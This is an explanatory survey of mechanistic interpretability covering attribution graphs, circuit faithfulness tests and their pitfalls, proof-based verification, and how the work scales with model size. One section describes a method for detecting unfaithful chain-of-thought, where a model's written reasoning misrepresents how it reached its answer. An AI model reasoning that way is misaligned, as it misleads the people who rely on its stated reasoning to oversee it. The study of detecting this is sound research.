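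Some interventions give results that are harder to explain. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model's output changed from 95 to 98, as if it had combined the correct tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the output was 91.

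Anthropic has released its circuit-tracing tools as open source, so outside researchers can now use the same method. The *circuit-tracer* library computes and displays graphs for models for which transcoders have been trained, and lets users test the graphs by changing features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to images and text in Gemma-3-4b-it, though human experts still worked out the final circuits.

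### How well the graphs match the model

Without error nodes or frozen attention, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test harder by excluding tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. They also used only prompts that the original got right, so the replacement failed on about half of the predictions it was supposed to explain.

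Researchers tested individual connections by ablating features in the original model and comparing the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph was a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. A broader test applied the same disturbance to the original and replacement models. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew with each layer, so the graphs are more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains.

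Some of the intervention tests are also easier to pass than they look. Suppose a graph shows A activating B, and B activating C. The researchers inhibit A, fix the outputs of the MLP blocks over a range of layers, and keep attention frozen. Within that range, the test's setup determines the change in B, so only the later effects, on C and on the answer, can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

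They estimate, roughly and subjectively, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even there, they say, the explanation covers only a small fraction of the mechanism. They warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

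Tracing can fail completely on unusual prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature being off can determine the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know why these features were off, but they don't appear in the graph unless someone adds them.

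Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't show why a head attends to a particular word. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally" because an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

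### Attention, counting and long reasoning

Explaining why a head attends somewhere means considering features in pairs. If a query and a key are both sums of features, the head's score for a position is a sum over every combination of one feature from each:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the activations of features at the two positions, and wᵢⱼ shows how much that pair raises or lowers the score. In the Aunt Sally example, the pair "current word is Aunt" and "previous word was Aunt" should have a large weight. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder averages 235 active features per token, which allows up to about 55,000 pairs for each head and pair of positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in July 2025, explains attention patterns through feature interactions and adds these explanations to the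 graphs.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. If earlier lines are 80 characters long and the current one has 76, a seven-letter word won't fit. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. The study found that it represents the running count as a position along a curve in activation space. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line's width, which lets them detect when the end of the line is near.

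Transcoder features divide such a curve into overlapping pieces, each active over a range of counts. An attribution graph therefore shows many features where the model represents one gradually changing quantity, which can be described much more briefly as a curve. This study explains an attention mechanism that ordinary attribution graphs would leave out, but doing so required a separate investigation of one narrow skill.

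Long written reasoning is hard to trace because each attribution graph explains only one token, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning would need 2,000 graphs. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) trace only a few tokens in each sentence. They first discard tokens that the model was almost certain to write. They then replace each remaining token with another, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and keep the tokens whose replacement most changes the sentence's meaning or the model's next predictions.

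Each resulting graph covers one sentence. A second neural network compresses the graphs, and the method compares the compressed sequence with the model's representations of the written sentences. A large mismatch suggests that the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Shen and colleagues report that their method detects such reasoning better than earlier methods on four datasets. However, it scores the reasoning as a whole and doesn't produce a circuit that someone could read and test step by step.

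## Can a circuit pass the tests and still be wrong?

Every method of finding circuits needs a way to tell good circuits from bad ones, and most use a faithfulness score, which measures how much of a behaviour survives when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. If a worse circuit can score higher than a better one, a more thorough search won't fix the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often worse circuits score higher.

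### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng and colleagues started with 14 circuits that other researchers had described. Four came from ordinary trained models, including GPT-2 small's circuit for picking the right name. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits planted during training (Gupta et al., 2024). For each circuit, they made altered versions by removing between one component and three-quarters of them, then adding the same number from elsewhere in the model. Since all versions of a circuit were the same size, none could do better just by including more of the model.

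Each version got two scores. Faithfulness measured how closely its probabilities matched the whole model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence. Agreement measured how often it gave the same answer as the whole model on 100 other prompts, always with resampled activations outside the circuit. For the task of choosing a later year, agreement instead measured how often the chosen year was later. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with lower agreement has the better faithfulness score.

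| Task | Misranked with resampling | Misranked with averages | Misranked with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Altered versions of the planted circuits sometimes had a better faithfulness score than the true circuit but lower agreement. With resampling, this happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons, depending on the circuit. The worst result came from one planted circuit tested with zeros, where it happened in 71.7% of comparisons and agreement was lower by 61 percentage points on average.

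Some misranking is unavoidable because the two scores measure different things. Suppose the model always gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%. Circuit A always gives "Mary" 60%, so its top answer always matches the model's, but its KL divergence is 0.23. Circuit B gives the same probabilities as the model on nine prompts out of ten and gives "Mary" 40% on the tenth, so its top answer matches only 90% of the time, but its average KL divergence is 0.06. Geng and colleagues would count this pair as misranked, although B is arguably the better match.

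The size of the loss therefore matters as much as the rate. With resampling, choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair from the four ordinary tasks typically lowered agreement by 1 percentage point, though in about one such pair in nine it lowered agreement by 5 points or more. With zeros, the typical loss was 14 points. Geng and colleagues also compared circuits found by four automated search methods. Resampling misranked 13% to 24% of the pairs from the ordinary tasks, depending on the method, with an average loss of 1 to 2 points.

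Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still run during the test, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from other prompts, averages or zeros. A circuit can score well because it works on these unusual inputs, even if it is a poor guide to what the model normally does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored to both circuits some of the signals that the intact model would have supplied. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on prompts that they had not used to choose the signals. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing signals was enough.

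This is good evidence about the cause, but it doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information the circuit should have computed itself. Agreement doesn't prove the mechanism is right either.

### The ablation is part of the question

The best-known faithfulness score, 87% for the name circuit, comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues replaced whole attention heads with their averages at the token positions their circuit left out. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with small variations. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and the median rose well above 100% when they did this with averages at specific positions. Using resampled activations instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Some scores were below zero, which means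 the circuit favoured the wrong name.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave the lower result for their circuit too. Miller and colleagues also found large differences between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

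A tiny transformer shows why no single ablation method is the correct one. Its weights come from a program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection into its attention head supplies only each token's position, which is the same for every text of the same length. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears irrelevant. Setting the connection to zero removes the information and breaks the program. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried found it perfectly.

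Researchers therefore have to decide whether keeping track of position is part of the behaviour they want to explain. They face a similar choice with the name circuit. Replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros tests whether the circuit includes the parts needed to produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences tests only how it chooses between names.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

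Some tests patch a single direction in a layer's activations instead of a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a patch can give the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Its example is a three-neuron network that copies its input, x, to its output. Neurons 1 and 3 equal x, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, so neuron 1 has no effect.

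Now suppose a researcher believes that the sum of neurons 1 and 2 carries x. To test this, the researcher runs the network with x = 1 and patches in the sum from a run with x = 5. The patch raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each neuron.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

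The output is exactly what the researcher predicted, but all of the change comes from neuron 2, which is never active on a real input. The chosen direction combines neuron 2 with a neuron that varies with the input but has no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Using distributed alignment search, which learns which direction to patch, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the name circuit. They argue that such directions probably exist in most MLP layers between two components that exchange information. They link the problem to fact editing, in which researchers change a model's weights to make it state a different fact. An edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the edited weights had stored the fact.

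*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". The copying network can also be described as computing x − x + x, with two routes through neurons 1 and 2 that normally cancel. On this view, the patch disturbs only one of the two routes and so reveals a real part of the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility but thought it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of routes that cancel perfectly.

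Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for detecting these cases. It removes the part of the direction that the output weights ignore, patches along what is left, and checks whether the effect shrinks. In the copying network, patching neuron 3, which carries x, gives 5, but the reduced patch gives only 1.8. The reduced patch for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the effect left is smaller for the correct direction than for the misleading one. If what is left is first rescaled to length 1, both directions give 5, so neither version of the test can distinguish them in this network.

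Wu and colleagues also object that the directions Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small changed the model's answer to the predicted one at most 4.2% of the time. They consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured the change in the logit difference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. The low rate makes the GPT-2 small result less striking, but in later experiments with planted pathways, Liu and Chen found many patches that did change the answer by the wrong route.

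In the copying network, ablating neuron 2 is a simple extra test that reveals the mistake, whichever description one prefers. If the neuron helped to carry x on ordinary inputs, ablating it would change the output, but it doesn't, because the neuron is always 0.

### Components that compensate

In GPT-2 small's name circuit, backup heads take over when a researcher ablates the name movers. Similarly, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one whole attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate. It also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most likely token. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce backups.

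Compensation makes the ablated layer look less important than it is, so a researcher may leave that layer out of the circuit. If the circuit includes the layer that compensates, it may still pass the faithfulness test, but it would describe how the model behaves after ablation.

### Several explanations for one network

A circuit can also pass every run of a test without being the only one that does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example built from "exclusive or" (XOR), an operation that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Leaving out one part that is always 0, the network has two inputs, x and y, and five parts:

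- A equals y.
- B and C both equal x.
- D and E both equal x XOR y.

The output combines all five parts with XOR. Since any value XOR itself is 0, B cancels C and D cancels E, so the output is y. Part A alone gives y, so it is a perfectly faithful circuit. But B and D together also give y, because x XOR (x XOR y) = y. The two circuits share no parts, both are right on every input, and removing any part from either one makes it fail.

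Removing parts from the whole network shows that each circuit leaves out a part that affects the output. Without A, the output is always 0, although the circuit of B and D excludes A. Without B, the output is x XOR y, although the other circuit excludes B. Combining different kinds of test can therefore rule out explanations that pass one test.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Even under the stricter tests of causal abstraction, more than one algorithm could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

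Nobody can list every candidate circuit in a large model, so the number of rivals to a typical published circuit is unknown. The problem also arises in networks that researchers have studied closely, as shown by disputes over how small networks add numbers and compose permutations.

### Circuits that change with the examples

The circuit a search finds also depends on the examples used to represent the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Méloux's group in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits found by a common search method. If two sets of prompts represent the same behaviour but give different circuits, at least some components probably reflect the choice of prompts.

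Anani and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the search:

1. Delete each example at random with some fixed probability, *p*.
2. Run any existing search method on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep only the components that appear in more than a share τ of the runs, with enough confidence to rule out luck.

For the components that survive, they prove that the repeated search would still include them after up to *r* changes to the original examples, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

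r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

In the main image experiments, *p* was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. With the same τ, covering 59 changes would require deleting 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large set.

In GPT-2 small, the largest language model tested, the most accurate stable circuit for picking names used 13% of the connections, while the ordinary search needed 30% for the same accuracy. The results for image networks are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the stable circuits were right 94% of the time and the whole network only 7%, so the circuits don't reproduce the network's behaviour on those photographs. Each circuit was also tested only on images from its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get 100%.

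Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a circuit is correct, because a search that returned the same wrong circuit every time would also pass this test.

### Known answers, proofs and valid statistics

Networks with planted circuits, such as those in InterpBench, let researchers compare an explanation with a known answer. These networks are small (the largest planted circuit that Geng and colleagues tested had 587 connections) and may be too easy a test. Among circuits found by automated search, resampling misranked 8.7% of pairs from the planted networks, compared with 18.0% of pairs from ordinary trained models.

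Hadad and colleagues replace sampled inputs with a proof. They join the whole network and the circuit into one larger network, then use verification software to check that the two outputs stay close for every input in a given range:

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the range

In most of their experiments, the range is all images that differ only slightly from three starting images. Circuits found by a conventional search, which tested only the starting images, stayed within the limit across the whole range 46.5% of the time at best and 9.5% at worst. Circuits from the search with proofs always did, and were only slightly larger. They also extend the method to replacement activations, requiring a circuit to work with every activation that a given range of inputs can produce, not just with zeros or averages.

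Searching with proofs is slow even for tiny networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it took about 50 minutes, while the conventional search took about a quarter of a second. The CIFAR-10 network had 72 filters, the most parts of any network tested, and every network had fewer than 300,000 parameters.

Compact proofs aim to guarantee how well a network performs, starting from its weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) applied them to one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a short list. Testing every list would prove such a network's accuracy, but there are 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. An explanation of how the network works shortens the proof by allowing many lists to be handled together. If the explanation is wrong or leaves too much out, the guaranteed accuracy drops, so the guaranteed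 accuracy measures the explanation's quality. The method is hard to extend to larger networks because the proof has to assume the worst about everything unexplained, and the accuracy lost to these assumptions adds up.

Statistical guarantees are weaker than proofs but can cover larger models. Researchers often check a score as results come in and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple 95% interval after 2,000 tests is the average ±0.030 if the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. Allowing for a check after every test widens it to ±0.070. A more efficient method, which accounts for how much the results vary, narrowed it to about ±0.005 for the name task in GPT-2 small, the largest model in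 the study.

In that task, Asiaee copied selected heads' activations from normal prompts into corrupted ones and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. Three name mover heads recovered 96% of it, and 110 tests were enough to establish that the true figure was at least 90%. This result about those heads is reliable, but the copied activations already contained the results of earlier steps, so it doesn't explain what determines which name the heads copy. Asiaee says the method estimates a chosen measure accurately but can't show that the measure captures the mechanism.

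### What a passed test supports

Passing a faithfulness test supports a limited claim. For the name circuit, the claim is that the circuit preserves most of the average gap between the two names on these sentence templates when the other heads are held at their averages. The test doesn't show that GPT-2 small normally uses only these heads, that it uses them as Wang and colleagues describe, or that they explain its answer to any particular sentence.

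Further tests can justify a stronger claim. The circuit should still account for the behavior under several kinds of ablation and on new prompts with different wording. Removing its parts from the whole model should have the effects that the explanation predicts, even after researchers disable likely backups. Tests are most convincing when a rival explanation predicts a different result. A proof removes sampling uncertainty, but only for the inputs and the measure it covers.

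A low score needs the same caution, because one failed test may reflect the ablation rather than a mistake in the explanation.

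## Why does the work grow so fast with model size?

Explaining a network takes computing power to run interventions, people's time to form and check hypotheses, and further work to combine explanations of single prompts into general rules. Better algorithms have greatly reduced the computing power needed for interventions. But researchers still spend hours on each hypothesis, and an explanation that holds for one prompt may fail for the next.

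### Counting neurons and connections

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. At ten minutes each, one researcher would need 6,144 hours, or about three working years, to label them all. A small team could do that, but labels don't explain how the neurons interact. Any neuron in one layer could affect any neuron in the next, which gives 11 × 3,072², or about 104 million pairs. At one minute per pair, checking them would take more than 800 working years.

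Because the layers communicate through the residual stream, a neuron can also affect neurons in any later layer. For L layers with w neurons each, the counts are

neurons = L × w
pairs in adjacent layers = (L − 1) × w²
pairs in any two layers = ½ × L × (L − 1) × w²

| Model | Layers × neurons per layer | Neurons | Working years at ten minutes each | Pairs in adjacent layers | Pairs in any two layers |
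|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 | 3 | 104 million | 623 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 | 38 | 6.4 billion | 102 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 × 21,504 | 1,333,248 | 111 | 28 billion | 874 billion |

Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025, has about 220 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. It has only 36 times as many neurons, but 1,400 times as many pairs of neurons. The work of labelling neurons therefore grows more slowly than the model, while the work of checking connections between them grows faster. The neuron and pair counts leave out attention heads. The largest open models, such as Kimi K3, have trillions of parameters.

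Most of the pairs don't matter, because neurons are active on only some tokens. If two neurons were each active on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, they would be active together on one token in 10,000. For a pair to matter, the earlier neuron also has to write in a direction that the later one reads. For a narrow behaviour, the number of pairs can be manageable. The roughly 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement form at most 4,950 pairs.

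Sparsity helps less with ordinary text. Gemma 3 27B needs about 286,000 neurons at each token to predict text nearly as well as usual, and these form about 40 billion pairs. Most of these pairs are probably only weakly connected, but researchers still need a way to find the strong connections, and the set of neurons will be different at the next token.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Testing connections one at a time becomes impractical as models grow. If one run of GPT-2 small took a hundredth of a second, testing its 104 million adjacent pairs on a single prompt would take 12 days. Gemma 3 27B has about 270 times as many pairs, and each run takes roughly 220 times as much computation, so the same test on the same hardware would take nearly 2,000 years.

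Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs, so the compute it needs grows only about as fast as the model, but the estimates can be wrong. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) criticises automated methods for relying on either inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations, and proposes treating the search for circuits as an optimisation problem instead.

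Finding the smallest circuit is harder than measuring single connections, because it means choosing a set of parts. Thirty neurons form over a billion possible sets. For the neurons in GPT-2 small, the number of sets has more than 11,000 digits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether an algorithm could avoid checking every set. It treats each neuron in an MLP as a separate part and proves how hard various searches are in the worst case.

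| Task | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit below a given size that gives the network's output for one input | NP-complete |
| Find one that does so for every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every circuit able to produce the behaviour | NP-hard |
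| Find a working circuit and one neuron it can't do without, for one input | Easy |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Easy |
| Check whether a behaviour survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group | Manageable if the group is small |

A solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on every input can take far longer, since even 100 on-off inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

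The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow. Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty either, because it has been proved that, under the field's usual assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee finding one.

The fifth row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit with at least one essential neuron. Such a circuit is easy to find. Suppose the neurons are removed one by one, in any order. The whole network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must break the behaviour. A computer can find such a point among 36,864 neurons in about 16 tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of irrelevant neurons.

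These results need not stop researchers in practice. A problem counts as hard in the worst case even if only contrived networks make it hard, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Researchers also rarely need the smallest possible circuit. Finally, software can solve many large examples of satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, which asks whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The NP-complete searches in the table can be rewritten as satisfiability problems, so the same software might help with some of them.

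Adolfi and colleagues doubt that real networks are so convenient. They note that existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful, too large or inconsistent with each other. This evidence is indirect, because search methods can also disagree when researchers choose different ablations or prompts.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Once a computer finds a circuit, a person still has to understand it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested both steps on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind with 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

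"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D. The study needed a large model, because a much smaller version lacked this ability. On a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the 70-billion-parameter one chose it 68% of the time. The paper examines only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer, and it uses only six subjects in which the model did especially well.

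Three existing techniques worked on the larger model: activation patching, inspecting attention patterns, and logit attribution. Logit attribution calculates how much each component's output directly raises the score of the right letter, and one run gives this figure for every component.

With these techniques, the group found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter. When the group copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into the model's run on another, the model recovered most of its performance on the first question.

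The group also described part of the mechanism. Some heads, which they called "content gatherers", bring information from the text of the right answer to the last token. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it into the prediction. The group could reduce the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without harming performance. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron.

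This suggested that the heads represent an item's place in a list, so that B means "second". Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the format of the questions. Removing the introduction or using different separators made little difference. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. An item's place in the list was therefore only part of what the heads represented, and the group could not say exactly what the rest was.

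Other results remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later components compensated. The group treated each MLP block as a single unit, so they did not explain what its neurons do. They called the manual work "very labor intensive" and wanted future research to automate more of it.

It was practical to find the important components in Chinchilla, which has hundreds of times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but not to work out what they represent, even for a skill as narrow as choosing a letter.

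### Hours per explanation

Published estimates of how long a person needs to interpret one prompt are rough, but they agree fairly well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits its method finds, even for prompts of only tens of words. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites a podcast's estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. Annotating the Dallas prompt's graph by hand for that paper took several days.

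Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, two hours per prompt means about eight hours per useful explanation, and that explanation covers only a fraction of the computation behind one token.

These figures don't show how the time per graph changes with model size, since nobody seems to have timed the same people on comparable graphs from small and large models. The total work can grow even if that time stays the same, because larger models have more abilities to explain. Someone studying the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, for example, would never have had to explain how it chooses the right letter, because it lacks that ability. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

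### From one prompt to a general rule

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that explaining many single decisions, for example by highlighting the important parts of each input, need not add up to an understanding of the whole system. They recommend mechanistic research because it looks for general facts about how a system is organised, and they accept that it may take much more time and labour.

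Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which called an apple a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and predicted similar ones. A circuit for a single photograph might have shown that the label mattered without revealing that the same neurons generally respond to both pictures and words.

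An attribution graph for one prompt has the same limitation. It may show that a "Texas" feature leads to "Austin", but not whether the model finds other capitals the same way, and each new test takes more work. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how far circuits carry over between versions of the same task. One task was to read which object is in which box and then name the object in a given box. The versions differed in wording, complexity, subject matter or which box the question asked about.

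Researchers compared 136 pairs of task versions across four tasks and three models. In only 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

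The result is less general than it sounds because 101 of the 136 pairs come from the box task. All nine pairs from a task about continuing repeated sequences transferred in both directions. Any drop larger than random variation also counted as a failed transfer, so some failures may have been small.

Averaging over more prompts doesn't solve the problem, because it can combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition and box questions. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on box questions, and the one found on box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could conclude that the model uses one method for both tasks. Rai and colleagues therefore group prompts by which connections seem to matter,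 then search for a circuit in each group.

Even the familiar name task may not have a single circuit. Franco and Rohr (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that circuits for individual prompts cluster by sentence structure. Attention heads in different clusters receive different signals and use them differently to identify the right name.

The level of detail also affects how widely a circuit applies. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks stayed much the same within a task, but they were so similar across tasks that ablating another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their task but varied much more across parts of the task. Fine-grained explanations therefore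 involve more parts to study, with less reason to expect the same parts to matter on the next prompt.

Circuits can still support limited predictions about new cases. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) examined whether models use the same circuit for sums written in words as for sums written in digits. A model that did not use its digit circuit on a worded problem almost always got the problem wrong, but a model that did use it could still fail.

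### Long outputs from agents

AI agents make this harder because they produce so much text. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens in a day's work, explaining every token at two hours per graph would take 200,000 hours, or 100 working years.

The graphs would also be much larger. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder averages 235 active features per token. At that rate, a 50-token prompt has about 12,000 active features before pruning, and a 100,000-token history has more than 23 million.

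Most of an agent's tokens are routine, so researchers could skip them if they knew which tokens mattered. But an important decision may not correspond to a single token. An agent might misread an error message, write a mistaken note about it, and delete the wrong file hours later because of the note. A graph for the token that names the file could lead back to the note, but the note would appear there only as input. To find the original mistake, researchers would have to trace the note, and then whatever the note depended on.

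### Might larger models be easier to explain?

Neurons in larger models may represent more specific concepts, as they did in the image classifiers that Cammarata trained. Larger models may also reuse more of their parts. Anthropic asked models for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found many of the same features active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If that is typical, one explanation in a large model could cover cases that need separate explanations in a small one.

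Reuse has limits, though. Franco and Rohr found that, on a four-language version of the name task, models reused the same components but often sent language-specific signals between them. Someone who understood the English circuit would know which components to examine in the other languages, but would still have to work out what the signals meant.

Cleaner neurons would also have to be much faster to study to make up for their number. To label every neuron in Gemma 3 27B in the 6,144 hours allowed for GPT-2 small, a researcher would have about 17 seconds for each, which might be enough if most neurons had one obvious meaning. To check the connections in the same time as for GPT-2 small, researchers would have to check each pair 1,400 times faster or rule out a much larger share of the pairs in advance. Clear labels could help rule out pairs by showing which connections make no sense, but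 the number of neurons involved in each prediction still rises with model size.

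## How much of the work can be automated?

Explaining a circuit involves four tasks: finding the components that matter, describing what each one does, working out the algorithm they carry out together, and checking that algorithm against the network. Search methods such as ACDC and attribution patching already automate much of the search for components. Language models can describe neurons and features far faster than people can. AI agents that write code and run experiments with little supervision have begun to propose algorithms for whole circuits. The agents are much less reliable at checking their proposals.

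### Describing a neuron automatically

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the description of neurons in GPT-2 with a loop of three steps:

1. One language model reads passages along with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. Another model sees only the description and some passages, and predicts the activation on each token.
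3. The description's score depends on how well the predicted activations match the real ones.

Suppose a neuron responds to cities, and the score is the correlation between the two sets of activations.

| | She | flew | from | Paris | to | Rome | by | jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
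| Predicted from "air travel" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

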